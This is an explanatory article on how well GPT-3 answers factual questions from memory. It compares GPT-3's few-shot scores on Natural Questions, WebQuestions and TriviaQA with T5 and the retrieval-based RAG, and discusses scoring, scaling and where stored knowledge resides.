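# GPT-3's few-shot question answering and the limits of knowledge stored in model weights

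## What it means for a model to answer from memory

GPT-3 is a language model, a program that continues text, which OpenAI introduced in 2020. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested it on more than two dozen language tasks. One was answering factual questions without consulting any documents, so the model had to rely on what was stored in its weights, the numbers set during training. GPT-3 beat a system that could look up passages on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, but trailed the same system on Natural Questions and WebQuestions, two sets built from Google searches. These mixed results bear on two questions that have outlasted GPT-3: how many facts a network can hold in its weights, and how many of those facts a user can get back out.

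### How a fact gets into the weights

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It computes these probabilities with a long series of multiplications and additions. The adjustable numbers in that calculation are the model's parameters, or weights, and GPT-3 has 175 billion of them.

Training repeatedly takes a passage from a large collection of text, has the network predict the next word, and adjusts the weights to make the true next word slightly more probable. The penalty for a poor prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the true word. For example, if the passage is "Franklin D. Roosevelt was born in January" and the next word is "1882", the penalty is about 4.6 if the network gave "1882" a 1% probability, and about 0.7 if it gave it 50%. Over many sentences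 about Roosevelt, training can lower the penalty by adjusting the weights to link him with the year. Nobody enters the date separately, and the program doesn't mark the sentence as a fact rather than a line of dialogue.

*How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer, 2020) uses the example of Roosevelt's birth to explain the same process in T5. T5 is a Google model that learns by filling gaps in sentences instead of predicting what comes next.

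Freebase, the database behind WebQuestions, stores each fact as a three-part record that an editor can find, correct or delete. Berant, Chou and colleagues (2013), in *Semantic Parsing on Freebase from Question-Answer Pairs*, give the example (BarackObama, PlaceOfBirth, Honolulu), one of 596 million records in the version they used. A neural network has no such records to edit, and *Open Problems and a Hypothetical Path Forward in LLM Knowledge Paradigms* (2025) describes a model's knowledge as statistical associations between tokens. On that description, answering a question amounts to computing p(answer | question), the probability of the answer's text given the question's text. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, add that facts and language patterns are mixed together across billions of parameters, which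 makes any single fact hard to inspect, verify or update.

Research reviewed in *The Future of Facts* (2026) narrows the location of stored knowledge to the feed-forward layers (the blocks of the network that process each token separately). In a network shaped like GPT-3, those layers contain about two-thirds of the weights, so this is still far from a precise location.

Researchers call information in a model's weights *parametric memory*, and information kept outside them, in a database or an indexed collection of passages, *non-parametric memory*. Roberts and colleagues point out that nothing in the training objective ensures that a model will store a given fact in its weights. *LMEnt* (2025), which compares a model at successive points in its training, shows that the model also loses some facts it had learned earlier, including very common ones.

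Still, a good deal of factual knowledge ends up in a model's weights. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019) provided early evidence by testing whether models, including Google's BERT, could fill the blank in factual statements like "The theory of relativity was developed by ___". With no further training, BERT was competitive with older methods that were given some of the correct information. It also learned some kinds of fact much more readily than others.

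### Open and closed books

*Open-domain question answering* means answering factual questions on any subject when nobody supplies a passage containing the answer. Lee, Chang and Toutanova (2019), in *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering*, define the task only by what goes in, a question, and what comes out, a short answer. Where the evidence comes from is up to the designer of the system. (In reading comprehension, an easier task, the system gets the relevant passage along with the question.)

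Roberts and colleagues compare the two main designs to two kinds of exam. An *open-book* system can search an outside collection while answering a question. A retriever selects passages likely to help, and another component produces an answer from them. In Lee and colleagues' system, for instance, the retriever selected from more than 13 million blocks of English Wikipedia text. A *closed-book* system gets only the question, like a student who had to memorise the material beforehand.

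The comparison with a closed-book exam is useful but has two limits. First, a student revises for the exam, whereas ordinary next-word training does not favour the sentences that a later test will cover. Second, an open-book system's score reflects what is stored in its weights as well as what it looks up, so the gap between open-book and closed-book scores does not cleanly measure how much looking things up adds.

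### Showing the task in the prompt

A model trained only to continue text has not been trained specifically to answer questions. One way to adapt it is *fine-tuning*, which means training the weights further on examples of the task, typically thousands to hundreds of thousands of them. Brown and colleagues instead put solved examples into the prompt, the text that the model continues, and left the weights unchanged.

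A *one-shot* prompt gives the model one solved example before the question, as in "Q: What is solid CO2 commonly called? A: Dry ice. Q: What does a hygrometer measure? A:", which the model should continue with "humidity". A *zero-shot* prompt has no solved examples, and a *few-shot* prompt has K of them, usually between 10 and 100. GPT-3 can take in only 2,048 tokens at once, which limits K. The examples came at random from each task's training questions.

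The choice between fine-tuning and prompting matters in a study of memory because fine-tuning on tens of thousands of question-answer pairs can put new facts into the weights as well as teach the model the format of the test. Prompting leaves the weights unchanged, so unless one of the examples gives the answer away, a correct reply from GPT-3 has to come from its original training. Brown and colleagues therefore call their test stricter than earlier closed-book work.

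GPT-3's scores on all three question sets rose with the number of examples in the prompt. The examples did not change the weights and seldom contained the fact being asked about, so the weights must already have held the facts needed for some of the questions GPT-3 failed zero-shot, or at least enough of a trace of them to produce the right answer.

### Three sets of questions

*Natural Questions* (Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues, 2019) uses real queries of eight words or more that several people had sent to Google within a short time and that returned a Wikipedia page among the top five results. An annotator read that page and marked the passage that answered the question and, where possible, a short answer inside it. Four experts checked a sample and judged 84% of the short answers correct. Lee and colleagues made the open-domain version by discarding the Wikipedia pages and keeping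 only questions with answers of at most five tokens.

The questions in WebQuestions also come from Google, but from its search suggestions. Berant and colleagues started with "Where was Barack Obama born?" and followed the suggestions from one question to the next until they had visited a million. They sent 100,000 of these to paid online workers, who had to pick the answer from the Freebase page of the person or thing in the question. This restriction affected the answers. For example, the workers chose "President of the United States" as what James Madison is most famous for, though Berant and colleagues would have preferred his authorship of the Bill of Rights.

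For *TriviaQA*, Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017) collected some 95,000 questions with their answers from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites. In a sample of 200, about 93% of the answers were titles of Wikipedia articles. These included the names of people, places and films, but also ordinary words such as "soup".

The table gives a question from each set, the number of test questions in its open-domain version, and the average number of accepted answers. The question counts come from Lee and colleagues, and the answer averages come from *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets* (Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel, 2020).

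| Set | Sample question | Answer | Test questions | Accepted answers per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | What does the zip in zip code stand for? | Zone Improvement Plan | 3,610 | 1.2 |
| WebQuestions | What airport is closer to downtown Houston? | William P. Hobby Airport | 2,032 | 2.4 |
| TriviaQA | In which country did the Battle of El Alamein take place? | Egypt | 11,313 | 13.7 |

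Unlike most people who type a query into Google, people who write quiz questions already know the answer, and Lee and colleagues warn that they leave hints that a genuine enquirer would not. One TriviaQA question asks who became president of the Mormons in 1844, organised their settlement in Utah in 1847 and founded Salt Lake City. Joshi and colleagues note that the last clue is enough to identify Brigham Young. A closed-book model may need to have stored only one of the three associations to answer such a question, whereas a bare search query often contains only one clue. This could account for part of GPT-3's better performance on TriviaQA, apart from how many facts its weights hold.

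### How the scorer decides

All three comparisons use *exact match*. The scoring program converts the model's answer and the reference answers to lower case and removes articles, punctuation and extra spaces. The model's answer then scores one if it is identical to any of the references, and zero otherwise.

One Natural Questions item that Roberts and colleagues examined is about who plays Red in the television series *Orange Is the New Black*. The only reference answer is "kate mulgrew". A model that answers "Kate Mulgrew." is marked correct, because scoring ignores the capitals and the full stop. T5 answered "katherine kiernan maria mulgrew", the same actress's full name, and was marked wrong.

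The length of the reference list therefore affects the score. For a TriviaQA question about the painter of *Nude Descending a Staircase*, the list includes "Marcel Duchamp", several spellings of his full name, and his pseudonym "R. Mutt". An unusual but correct answer is much more likely to match a reference on TriviaQA than on Natural Questions, where most questions have only one.

### Four reasons for a wrong answer

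A closed-book score is not a reliable count of the facts in a model's weights. For example, one WebQuestions item asks what school the cartoonist Burne Hogarth established, and the reference answer is the School of Visual Arts. A model that scores zero on this item may have failed for any of four reasons, and its answer reveals little about which. Roberts and colleagues observed that T5 produced realistic-looking answers even when it was unsure.

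Perhaps the training text never mentioned that Hogarth founded the school. Researchers who have the text can check this by counting the passages that name both. This explanation looks weak for GPT-3 on Natural Questions. The answers in that set come from Wikipedia pages, and GPT-3's training went through the English Wikipedia about 3.4 times, so most of the relevant sentences were probably in the training text.

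GPT-3 may miss a fact because its training text never mentioned it, or because training failed to store it. Searching the text cannot show whether training stored the fact. Capacity experiments provide better evidence. Researchers train networks on invented facts, so they know exactly what went in, and measure how much information each network retains per parameter. If GPT-3 missed facts because it had reached its storage capacity, these experiments should show roughly where that limit is.

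A third possibility is that the weights hold the fact but the question doesn't elicit it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) separates *encoding*, whether the model can complete the fact in a context like the original text, from *recall*, whether it can produce the fact in reply to an ordinary question. A model might correctly finish a sentence from Hogarth's biography and still miss the quiz question. Across 13 models tested on facts from Wikipedia, failed recall caused more errors than missing encoding. Recognising a correct fact is also a separate ability from recalling it, and *The Future of Facts* reports that the two appear at different points in training. An ordinary closed-book test measures only recall, so it can underestimate how many facts the weights hold.

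Finally, the model's answer may have been correct but marked wrong. If it had answered "SVA", exact match would have given it zero unless that abbreviation was on the list of accepted answers. Finding such cases requires people or a more forgiving scorer to check the rejected answers.

Asking one model the same questions with and without a relevant passage in the prompt reveals more about the causes of wrong answers than comparing GPT-3 with an open-book system. Those two systems differ in size, training text and fine-tuning as well as in access to documents, so comparing them does not separate the causes. If the passage turns a wrong answer into a right one, the model could handle the question and the scorer could accept its wording. The model probably failed to recall the fact, though the experiment cannot show whether the fact was missing from the training text, missing from the weights,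 or stored but not retrieved.

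## GPT-3's scores on three question sets

Brown and colleagues trained GPT-3 once, on 300 billion tokens of text. Filtered pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, made up about 60% of the text. A smaller collection of web pages supplied 22%, two collections of books 16%, and English Wikipedia 3%. They also trained seven smaller models, the smallest with 125 million parameters, on 300 billion tokens each. They ran the same three closed-book tests on all eight models, so the results show how scores changed with the number of parameters for a fixed amount of training text.

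### Prompts and answers

The prompts labeled questions and answers only with "Q:" and "A:". Brown and colleagues' sample prompt for WebQuestions is "Q: What school did burne hogarth establish? A:", and their sample for Natural Questions is "Q: Who played tess on touched by an angel? A:". Both leave proper names in lowercase. The TriviaQA sample, about the painter of *Nude Descending a Staircase*, reads like a printed quiz question.

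In the few-shot condition, the prompt contained 64 solved examples for each of the three question sets. The testing program drew new examples for each test question, so one lucky choice of examples could not determine a score.

A separate program has to turn GPT-3's next-token probabilities into an answer. The simplest method picks the most probable token at each step, but it can get stuck with a poor first word. Brown and colleagues used *beam search* with a width of four, which keeps the four most probable partial answers, extends each by one token, keeps the best four results, and repeats until the answers end. Each added token multiplies an answer's probability by a number below one, so long answers tend to score lower than short ones. A length penalty, set to 0.6, partly corrects for this.

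The answer then counts only if it exactly matches the reference. The reference for the question about Tess is an unusually long string containing the actress's birth name, her birth and death dates, and her stage name, so a model that replied "Della Reese" would score zero.

### The scores

The table gives the percentage of questions that GPT-3 answered correctly.

| Set | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot (K = 64) |
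|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 |
| WebQuestions | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 |
| TriviaQA | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 |

GPT-3 correctly answered about 1,080 of the 3,610 test questions in Natural Questions, or 29.9%. Brown and colleagues cite a score of 4% for GPT-2, OpenAI's previous model, which had 1.5 billion parameters and also answered without fine-tuning.

Adding examples to the prompt raised GPT-3's score by 7 points on TriviaQA, 15 on Natural Questions and 27 on WebQuestions, where the score nearly tripled. With no examples, GPT-3 did about equally badly on Natural Questions and WebQuestions, the two sets of Google questions, but with 64 it scored almost 12 points higher on WebQuestions.

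### Eight sizes of the same model

Brown and colleagues also report the few-shot scores of the smaller models. The second column below shows the 300 billion training tokens divided by the number of parameters, a ratio that matters later.

| Parameters | Training tokens per parameter | Natural Questions | WebQuestions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2,400 | 1.72 | 5.46 | 6.96 |
| 350 million | 857 | 4.46 | 12.6 | 16.3 |
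| 760 million | 395 | 7.89 | 15.9 | 26.5 |
| 1.3 billion | 231 | 9.72 | 19.6 | 32.1 |
| 2.7 billion | 111 | 13.2 | 24.8 | 42.3 |
| 6.7 billion | 45 | 17.0 | 27.7 | 51.6 |
| 13 billion | 23 | 21.0 | 33.5 | 57.5 |
| 175 billion | 1.7 | 29.9 | 41.5 | 71.2 |

Every increase in model size raised the few-shot score on every question set. The zero-shot scores did not always rise with size. On Natural Questions, for instance, the 6.7-billion-parameter model scored 5.79 with no examples, slightly below the 2.7-billion-parameter model's 6.01.

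Scores on all three sets rise smoothly with model size, as Brown and colleagues say, but they rise more slowly at the end. Each model is roughly two to three times the size of the one before it, except for the last, which is much larger, so the gains are easier to compare per doubling of parameters. From the smallest model to the largest, about 10.5 doublings, scores on Natural Questions rose by an average of 2.7 points per doubling. In the last step, from 13 billion to 175 billion parameters, they rose by 2.4 points for each of 3.75 doublings. The slowdown was sharper on the other two sets. WebQuestions scores rose by an average of 3.4 points per doubling overall but 2.1 in the last step, and TriviaQA scores by 6.1 overall but 3.7 in the last step.

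### What the pattern might mean

Brown and colleagues offer three explanations for these results. They write that the smooth growth in scores with model size may reflect the idea that "model capacity translates directly to more 'knowledge' absorbed in the parameters". Natural Questions tends to ask for fine details from Wikipedia, so GPT-3's low score there could reflect questions "testing the limits of GPT-3's capacity" and of its broad mix of training text. They also suggest that the questions in WebQuestions, or the style of the answers, differed from GPT-3's training text, and that Natural Questions may have had a similar mismatch.

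The table of sizes gives some support to the point about style. With 64 examples, the model with 760 million parameters scored 15.9 on WebQuestions. GPT-3 scored 14.4 with none, although it had 230 times as many parameters. The small model is very unlikely to have stored more of the relevant facts, so GPT-3's zero-shot score on this set must depend heavily on something other than storage, such as whether the model gives the kind of short answer that the reference list contains. On TriviaQA, however, none of the smaller models matched GPT-3's zero-shot score, even with 64 examples.

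Style is a less convincing explanation for GPT-3's few-shot errors. The prompt included 64 examples of the style, yet GPT-3 still failed on 70% of Natural Questions. That set also had the lowest few-shot scores at all eight model sizes, not just the largest.

The rise in question-answering scores with model size is weaker evidence for the argument from capacity than it looks, though the argument is plausible. Scores also rose with size on tasks that need hardly any stored facts. When the task was to remove stray punctuation and spaces from inside a word, the few-shot score rose from 0.11% for the smallest model to 67.2% for GPT-3. On two-digit addition, it rose from 2% to 100%. Larger models are better at inferring the task from a prompt, which could raise their question-answering scores even if they stored no more facts.

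Later experiments have better isolated the knowledge stored in a model's weights. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, wrote 1,400 questions, at seven levels of obscurity, about facts that a model cannot work out by reasoning, such as the year in which a little-known museum opened. Across 93 models with public weights, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the parameter count, which accounted for 91% of the variation. Each doubling in size therefore added a roughly constant amount of accuracy, much as it did for GPT-3 on Natural Questions. *NanoKnow* (2026) also found that accuracy rose with model size on Natural Questions. It used small models whose training text is searchable, so researchers can separate the questions whose answers appeared in that text from those whose answers did not, a breakdown that GPT-3's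 scores lack.

*Can Generative Pre-trained Language Models Serve as Knowledge Bases for Closed-book QA?* (2021) points out that GPT-3 did worse than T5, a much smaller but fine-tuned model, on WebQuestions and Natural Questions, and concludes that very large-scale training is not the final solution. The comparison is fair for Natural Questions, but on WebQuestions GPT-3 lost only to the version of T5 with extra training aimed at question answering and beat the ordinary version. The paper also suggests that GPT-3 may have already seen most of TriviaQA's questions and answers on the web, but Brown and colleagues' own check for overlapping text did not support this.

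Brown and colleagues were cautious about relying on size alone. They noted that the training objective gives every token equal weight, regardless of how important it is to predict, so a date that someone may later ask about counts no more than the word "the". They expected that scaling up pure text prediction would eventually hit limits and need to be supplemented with other methods.

### How large a model would match retrieval?

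The retrieval system in the comparison scored 44.5 on Natural Questions, 14.6 points above GPT-3. One way to judge the size of that gap is to estimate how many more parameters a closed-book model would need to close it if the trend continued.

Between its two largest sizes, GPT-3 gained about 2.37 points per doubling of parameters. At that rate, gaining another 14.6 points would take about 6.2 doublings, from 175 billion to roughly 12.5 trillion parameters. At the average rate over all eight sizes, about 2.70 points per doubling, it would take 5.4 doublings and roughly 7.5 trillion parameters. The largest model in Li's study had 1.6 trillion.

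The required size is much smaller for WebQuestions, where the retrieval system led by only 4 points. The same two methods put it at about 640 billion and 390 billion parameters. On TriviaQA, GPT-3 was already ahead. So even taken at face value, the arithmetic does not give a general number of parameters that a model needs to do without documents.

It should not be taken at face value, though. The biggest problem is that all eight models trained on the same amount of text. *Scaling laws*, formulas for how a model's error falls as its builders add parameters and data, show why this matters. A widely used one has the form

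L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the average penalty for predicting the next token, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants that researchers estimate from many training runs. E is the part of the penalty that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. If D stays at 300 billion, adding parameters can shrink only the middle term, so L cannot fall below the sum of E and the last term.

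*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) studied this trade-off in more than 400 models. It found that builders with a given computing budget should increase parameters and training tokens in equal proportion, and that the large models of the time were trained on far too little text for their size. To test this, the researchers trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on about four times as much data as DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter Gopher. Chinchilla outperformed both Gopher and GPT-3 on a wide range of tasks. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, gives the resulting rule of thumb as about 20 training tokens per parameter.

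GPT-3 was trained on 1.7 tokens per parameter. The 13-billion-parameter model had 23, close to the recommended 20, so the last step in the table goes from a model with about enough training text to one with far too little. That may be part of the reason the gains slowed there. A model with 12.5 trillion parameters trained on the same amount of text would have only one token for every 42 parameters. Following the recommended ratio at that size would take 250 trillion tokens, more than 800 times what GPT-3 was trained on.

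With more text, then, a model might reach 44.5 with far fewer parameters than the extrapolation suggests, though it is difficult to say how many fewer. *Agentic Large Language Models* stresses that minimising the average prediction penalty for a fixed training budget, as the 20-token rule does, is not the same as maximising the number of facts a model can recall. There is also some evidence that parameters are hard to replace. Li compared 100 models with known release dates and, after controlling for size, found no significant improvement in rare-fact accuracy over time, even though newer small models had become much better at reasoning tests.

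### Why the line may bend

A score cannot exceed 100%, so it cannot keep rising by a constant amount with each doubling. The gains probably stop before the score reaches 100%, because some reference answers are wrong and others omit acceptable wordings.

In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of bend by asking 16 models, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, for scholarly references on 24 topics and scoring each reference for accuracy and relevance. An S-shaped curve described the results. The smallest models mostly invented references, larger ones did steadily better, and the gains shrank as scores approached the top. On the fitted curve, doubling the number of parameters adds about 11 points out of 100 when the score is near 50, but only about 4 when it is near 90. The study covers just one kind of fact, and size and topic together explained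 60% of the variation, so the exact numbers do not apply to Natural Questions.

An S-shaped curve and Li's straight line are compatible. Li describes accuracy at each level of obscurity with a separate S-curve, which levels off in small models for easy questions and in large models for hard ones. Averaging several such curves gives a nearly straight line over a wide range of model sizes. Natural Questions also mixes common and obscure facts, which could explain why its scores look so straight. If so, the line would continue only while there were harder questions left for larger models to learn to answer.

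The effect on the extrapolation depends on where the ceiling is. If an S-curve through the scores of the two largest models has a ceiling of 100%, it is steepest at a size larger than GPT-3 and reaches 44.5 at about 5.6 trillion parameters. If flaws in the reference answers lower the ceiling to 60%, GPT-3 is already at the steepest part, and the required size rises to about 16 trillion. The eight scores are not enough to determine which ceiling is right.

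The slope is also uncertain. Between neighbouring models in the table, the gain on Natural Questions ranges from 1.8 points per doubling of parameters, among the smallest models, to 4.2, between 6.7 billion and 13 billion. The highest rate gives a required size of about 2 trillion parameters, and the lowest gives about 42 trillion. Neither rate is a reasonable choice, but the spread shows how much this kind of estimate depends on which points are used to draw the line.

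### A single training run

If the 3,610 Natural Questions items are a random sample of similar questions, GPT-3's score has a margin of error of about 1.5 points in either direction, so luck in the choice of questions cannot explain the 14.6-point gap. WebQuestions has only 2,032 items and a margin of about 2 points. The 4-point gap there is less certain, particularly since the retrieval system's score has its own margin of error.

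That margin accounts only for the choice of questions. Brown and colleagues trained only one model with 175 billion parameters, and when they discovered that a bug had left some test material in the training text, retraining was too expensive. Because they could not train a model of the same size on different text, their results cannot show how much of GPT-3's score came from its size and how much from its training text.

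*Scaling Language Models* (2021) allows a rough comparison with GPT-3 because it reports closed-book scores for Gopher and five smaller models from the same project. Gopher has 60% more parameters than GPT-3 and would have scored about 1.6 points higher on Natural Questions if it had followed GPT-3's recent trend. Instead, it scored slightly lower in the few-shot condition, and with no examples it scored 10.1 to GPT-3's 14.6. Gopher's zero-shot score also grew more slowly with size, gaining about 0.75 points per doubling from 7.1 billion to 280 billion parameters, while GPT-3's gained about 1.9 over a similar range.

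Gopher's developers suspected that the difference in scores came from the training text, because GPT-3's mix included 50% more examples from Wikipedia, the source of the answers in Natural Questions. This is a reasonable guess, although they did not test it by retraining and the two projects differed in other ways. If it is right, a different choice of text could cancel out the benefit of 100 billion extra parameters on this question set, and the rate at which scores rise with model size in one family of models is not a safe guide to another family.

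Gopher often added unrequested information to its answers, even with examples to follow, and exact-match scoring rejected many correct answers. GPT-3's scores are probably too low for the same reason. Apart from lucky guesses, its score of 29.9% is therefore best read as a minimum for the share of these answers that GPT-3 held in its weights. The run doesn't establish a maximum.

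## The two rivals in the comparison, T5 and RAG

OpenAI compared GPT-3 with two systems that their developers had fine-tuned for question answering. Google's T5 answered closed-book, as GPT-3 did. Facebook's RAG (retrieval-augmented generation) searched Wikipedia before answering. The table shows the exact-match scores OpenAI listed for both systems, along with GPT-3's few-shot results.

| System | Parameters | Natural Questions | WebQuestions | TriviaQA |
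|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAG | 626 million, plus an index | 44.5 | 45.5 | 68.0 |
| T5-11B with salient span masking | 11 billion | 36.6 | 44.7 | 60.5 |
| T5-11B | 11 billion | 34.5 | 37.4 | 50.1 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 29.9 | 41.5 | 71.2 |

### Fine-tuning T5 to answer from memory

The T5 models had already trained on about 1 trillion tokens, more than three times as many as GPT-3, before Roberts and colleagues adapted them to question answering. They fine-tuned the models separately on each question set for 10,000 steps of 196,608 tokens each, enough to go through the questions many times.

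| Model | Parameters | Natural Questions | WebQuestions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Base | 220 million | 27.0 | 29.1 | 29.1 |
| T5-Large | 770 million | 29.8 | 32.2 | 35.9 |
| T5-3B | 3 billion | 32.1 | 34.9 | 43.4 |
| T5-11B | 11 billion | 34.5 | 37.4 | 50.1 |

Larger T5 models did better on every set, but on Natural Questions the gain was only 1.3 points per doubling of parameters, about half of GPT-3's. T5 also started much higher, with the smallest T5 scoring 27.0 and the 350-million-parameter GPT-3 scoring 4.5.

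T5-Large practically tied with GPT-3 on Natural Questions, with less than 0.5% of the parameters. On TriviaQA, however, GPT-3 scored twice as high, a lead of 35 points. This difference between the two sets would be hard to explain if the scores simply counted the facts each model had stored.

Fine-tuning probably explains much of the tie, since it can teach a model some of the answers as well as their format. TensorFlow's dataset catalogue lists 87,925 training questions for the open-domain version of Natural Questions, whereas GPT-3 saw only 64 at a time. But TriviaQA has nearly as many training questions, so their number cannot explain why T5 did so much worse there. Size helps both families of models more on TriviaQA than on Natural Questions. T5 gained 3.7 points per doubling in size on TriviaQA, nearly three times its gain on Natural Questions, and GPT-3's gains show a similar but smaller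 difference.

### Hiding names and dates

T5 was originally trained to restore randomly hidden stretches of text, which made up about 15% of the tokens. In a sentence about Roosevelt's birth, the hidden words might be "was born in", which the model can restore without any facts about Roosevelt. *Salient span masking* always hides a name or a date instead. A BERT model first finds Wikipedia sentences that contain a name or date, and T5 is then trained to restore it.

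The method comes from REALM, an open-book system introduced in *Retrieval Augmented Language Model Pretraining* (2020). Roberts and colleagues borrowed the sentences and the masking but not the retriever. They trained T5-11B this way for another 100,000 steps before fine-tuning it. Its scores rose by 2.1 points on Natural Questions, 7.3 on WebQuestions and 10.4 on TriviaQA.

Their other experiments suggest that the improvement came from the choice of what to hide rather than from the extra Wikipedia text. When they trained a similar model on the same sentences with ordinary random masking, they saw no significant improvement. Further ordinary training on full Wikipedia articles had almost no effect either, perhaps because T5's web text already included many of them. When they trained a T5 model from scratch on only Wikipedia, it did much worse, probably because it went over such a small collection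 too many times.

So two models can be trained on the same sentences and still differ considerably in how many questions they answer. The experiments do not show whether salient span masking stored more facts or made the stored ones easier to produce. But they weaken the argument that GPT-3's low score on Natural Questions shows the limit of what 175 billion parameters can store. GPT-3's training gave names and dates no special weight, and T5's results suggest that such weighting can matter a good deal.

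T5's original training also included some labelled tasks, such as translation and reading comprehension, which GPT-3's did not. These tasks do not seem to have given T5 an advantage, since a version trained only on unlabelled text before salient span masking scored 37.9, 43.5 and 61.6 on the three sets, close to the main model's scores.

### Two sets of T5 scores

The final version of Roberts and colleagues' paper, from October 2020, reports lower scores for T5-11B than OpenAI's table does. With salient span masking, the model scores 34.8 on Natural Questions instead of 36.6, and 40.8 on WebQuestions instead of 44.7. GPT-3 appeared in May 2020, so OpenAI used an earlier version of the paper, and it copied those numbers correctly.

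The difference comes from how the researchers used the training questions. Google's notes on Hugging Face, a site that hosts trained models, describe two sets of models. The first set, whose training method produced the 36.6, was fine-tuned for 10,000 steps on all the Natural Questions training questions. The second was fine-tuned for 20,000 steps on 90% of the questions, with the other 10% held back to check progress. The final paper uses the second method and keeps whichever version of the model did best on the held-back questions.

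Both recipes start from the same trained model, so T5 had picked up the same facts from its original training text in both cases. Yet its score on Natural Questions fell by almost 2 points. The missing tenth of the questions may not account for all of the fall, because the number of steps changed too, but the fall shows that a fine-tuned model's closed-book score doesn't depend only on what it learned beforehand. The larger fall on WebQuestions would fit the explanation that the missing questions lowered the score, since that set has fewer than 4,000 training questions and each one matters more.

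In the revision, T5 with salient span masking goes from 3.2 points ahead of GPT-3 on WebQuestions to 0.7 points behind, though 0.7 points is too small a difference to mean much on 2,032 questions. T5 stays ahead on Natural Questions, but its lead shrinks from 6.7 points to 4.9. RAG's lead over T5 on WebQuestions grows from 0.8 points to 4.7, so a closed-book model had seemed nearly level with retrieval on that set only because of the earlier recipe.

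### How RAG answers a question

In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) built RAG from three existing networks. Two are BERT models of 110 million parameters each, which turn text into vectors (lists of numbers). The third is BART, a text generator with about 400 million parameters.

The researchers build the index before anyone asks a question. They cut the English Wikipedia of December 2018 into 21 million passages of 100 words. One BERT model, the document encoder, converts each passage z into a vector d(z), and the index stores all the vectors.

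When a question x arrives, the other BERT model, the query encoder, converts it into a vector q(x) of the same length. The system then looks for the passages whose vectors have the largest inner product with q(x). To compute an inner product, it multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. Comparing the question with all 21 million passages would be slow, so a search program finds the best matches approximately. The inner products also determine how much weight each passage gets:

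p(z|x) ∝ exp(d(z) · q(x))

BART then reads the question together with one passage at a time and assigns a probability to each possible answer y. For an answer of several tokens, this is the product of the probabilities of the tokens in order. Finally, RAG adds up the results over the retrieved passages:

p(y|x) ≈ Σ p(z|x) p(y|x,z)

Suppose the question is "What does a hygrometer measure?" and the system retrieves three passages. The passages and numbers here are invented.

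| Passage | Inner product | Weight of passage | Probability of "humidity" | Probability of "density" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hydrometer floats in a liquid and shows its density. | 12.0 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Weather stations use a hygrometer to record humidity. | 11.5 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| Some hygrometers contain a hair, which lengthens in damp air. | 11.1 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.05 |

The retriever has wrongly ranked a passage about a different instrument first. The total for "humidity" is 0.50 × 0.20 + 0.30 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.51. For "density" it is 0.50 × 0.60 + 0.30 × 0.01 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.31. RAG therefore answers "humidity", whereas a system that used only its top passage would have answered "density".

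The passage about hair helps even though it does not contain the word "humidity". Many open-book systems of the time were *extractive*: they could only copy an answer out of a passage, so they could not have used this one. One such system was DPR, which supplied RAG's retriever and scored 41.5 on Natural Questions.

Lewis and colleagues fine-tuned RAG on questions and answers without telling it which passage to use. Raising the probability of the right answer improves BART's reading and also moves the question's vector towards passages that helped. The passage vectors stay fixed, because changing the document encoder would mean converting the whole collection again, as REALM does periodically during its training. DPR's developers had already trained the retriever to find passages containing the answers to Natural Questions and TriviaQA questions.

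The formula above describes *RAG-Sequence*, which computes the probability of the whole answer given each passage and then sums over the passages. A second version, *RAG-Token*, sums over the passages separately for each token, so different passages can supply different words. OpenAI's table uses the better of the two scores on each dataset: RAG-Sequence's 44.5 on Natural Questions and 68.0 on TriviaQA, and RAG-Token's 45.5 on WebQuestions. RAG-Sequence scored 45.2 on WebQuestions, so mixing the two versions hardly affects the comparison.

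### How much comes from the passages?

When no retrieved passage contained the right answer to a Natural Questions question, RAG was still correct 11.8% of the time. An extractive system would have scored zero on these questions. Some of the correct answers probably came from BART's weights, and others from passages that contained clues but not the answer.

Lewis and colleagues also found that RAG combined retrieved passages with knowledge in its weights when it wrote quiz clues about Ernest Hemingway. A retrieved passage strongly influenced the first word of each book title, but after that no passage mattered much more than another. BART on its own, given the opening words "The Sun", completed the title *The Sun Also Rises*, which indicates that the title was already in the weights and the passage had prompted the model to produce it.

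Another experiment shows more directly where RAG's answers come from. Lewis and colleagues built a second index from a December 2016 copy of Wikipedia and listed 82 political offices worldwide that had changed hands by December 2018. Using each index in turn, they asked the same fine-tuned model questions like "Who is the President of Peru?"

| Index | Correct for 2016 office-holders | Correct for 2018 office-holders |
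|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 70% | 4% |
| December 2018 | 12% | 68% |

Only the index changed between the two runs, so the weights cannot explain the change in answers. The 12% may be higher than the 4% because 2018 articles often mention a leader's predecessor, while 2016 articles could rarely name a successor. With only 82 offices, each percentage has a margin of error of up to about 10 points, but that is small compared with the differences in the table. Updating GPT-3 would have meant retraining it or putting the new facts into its prompt.

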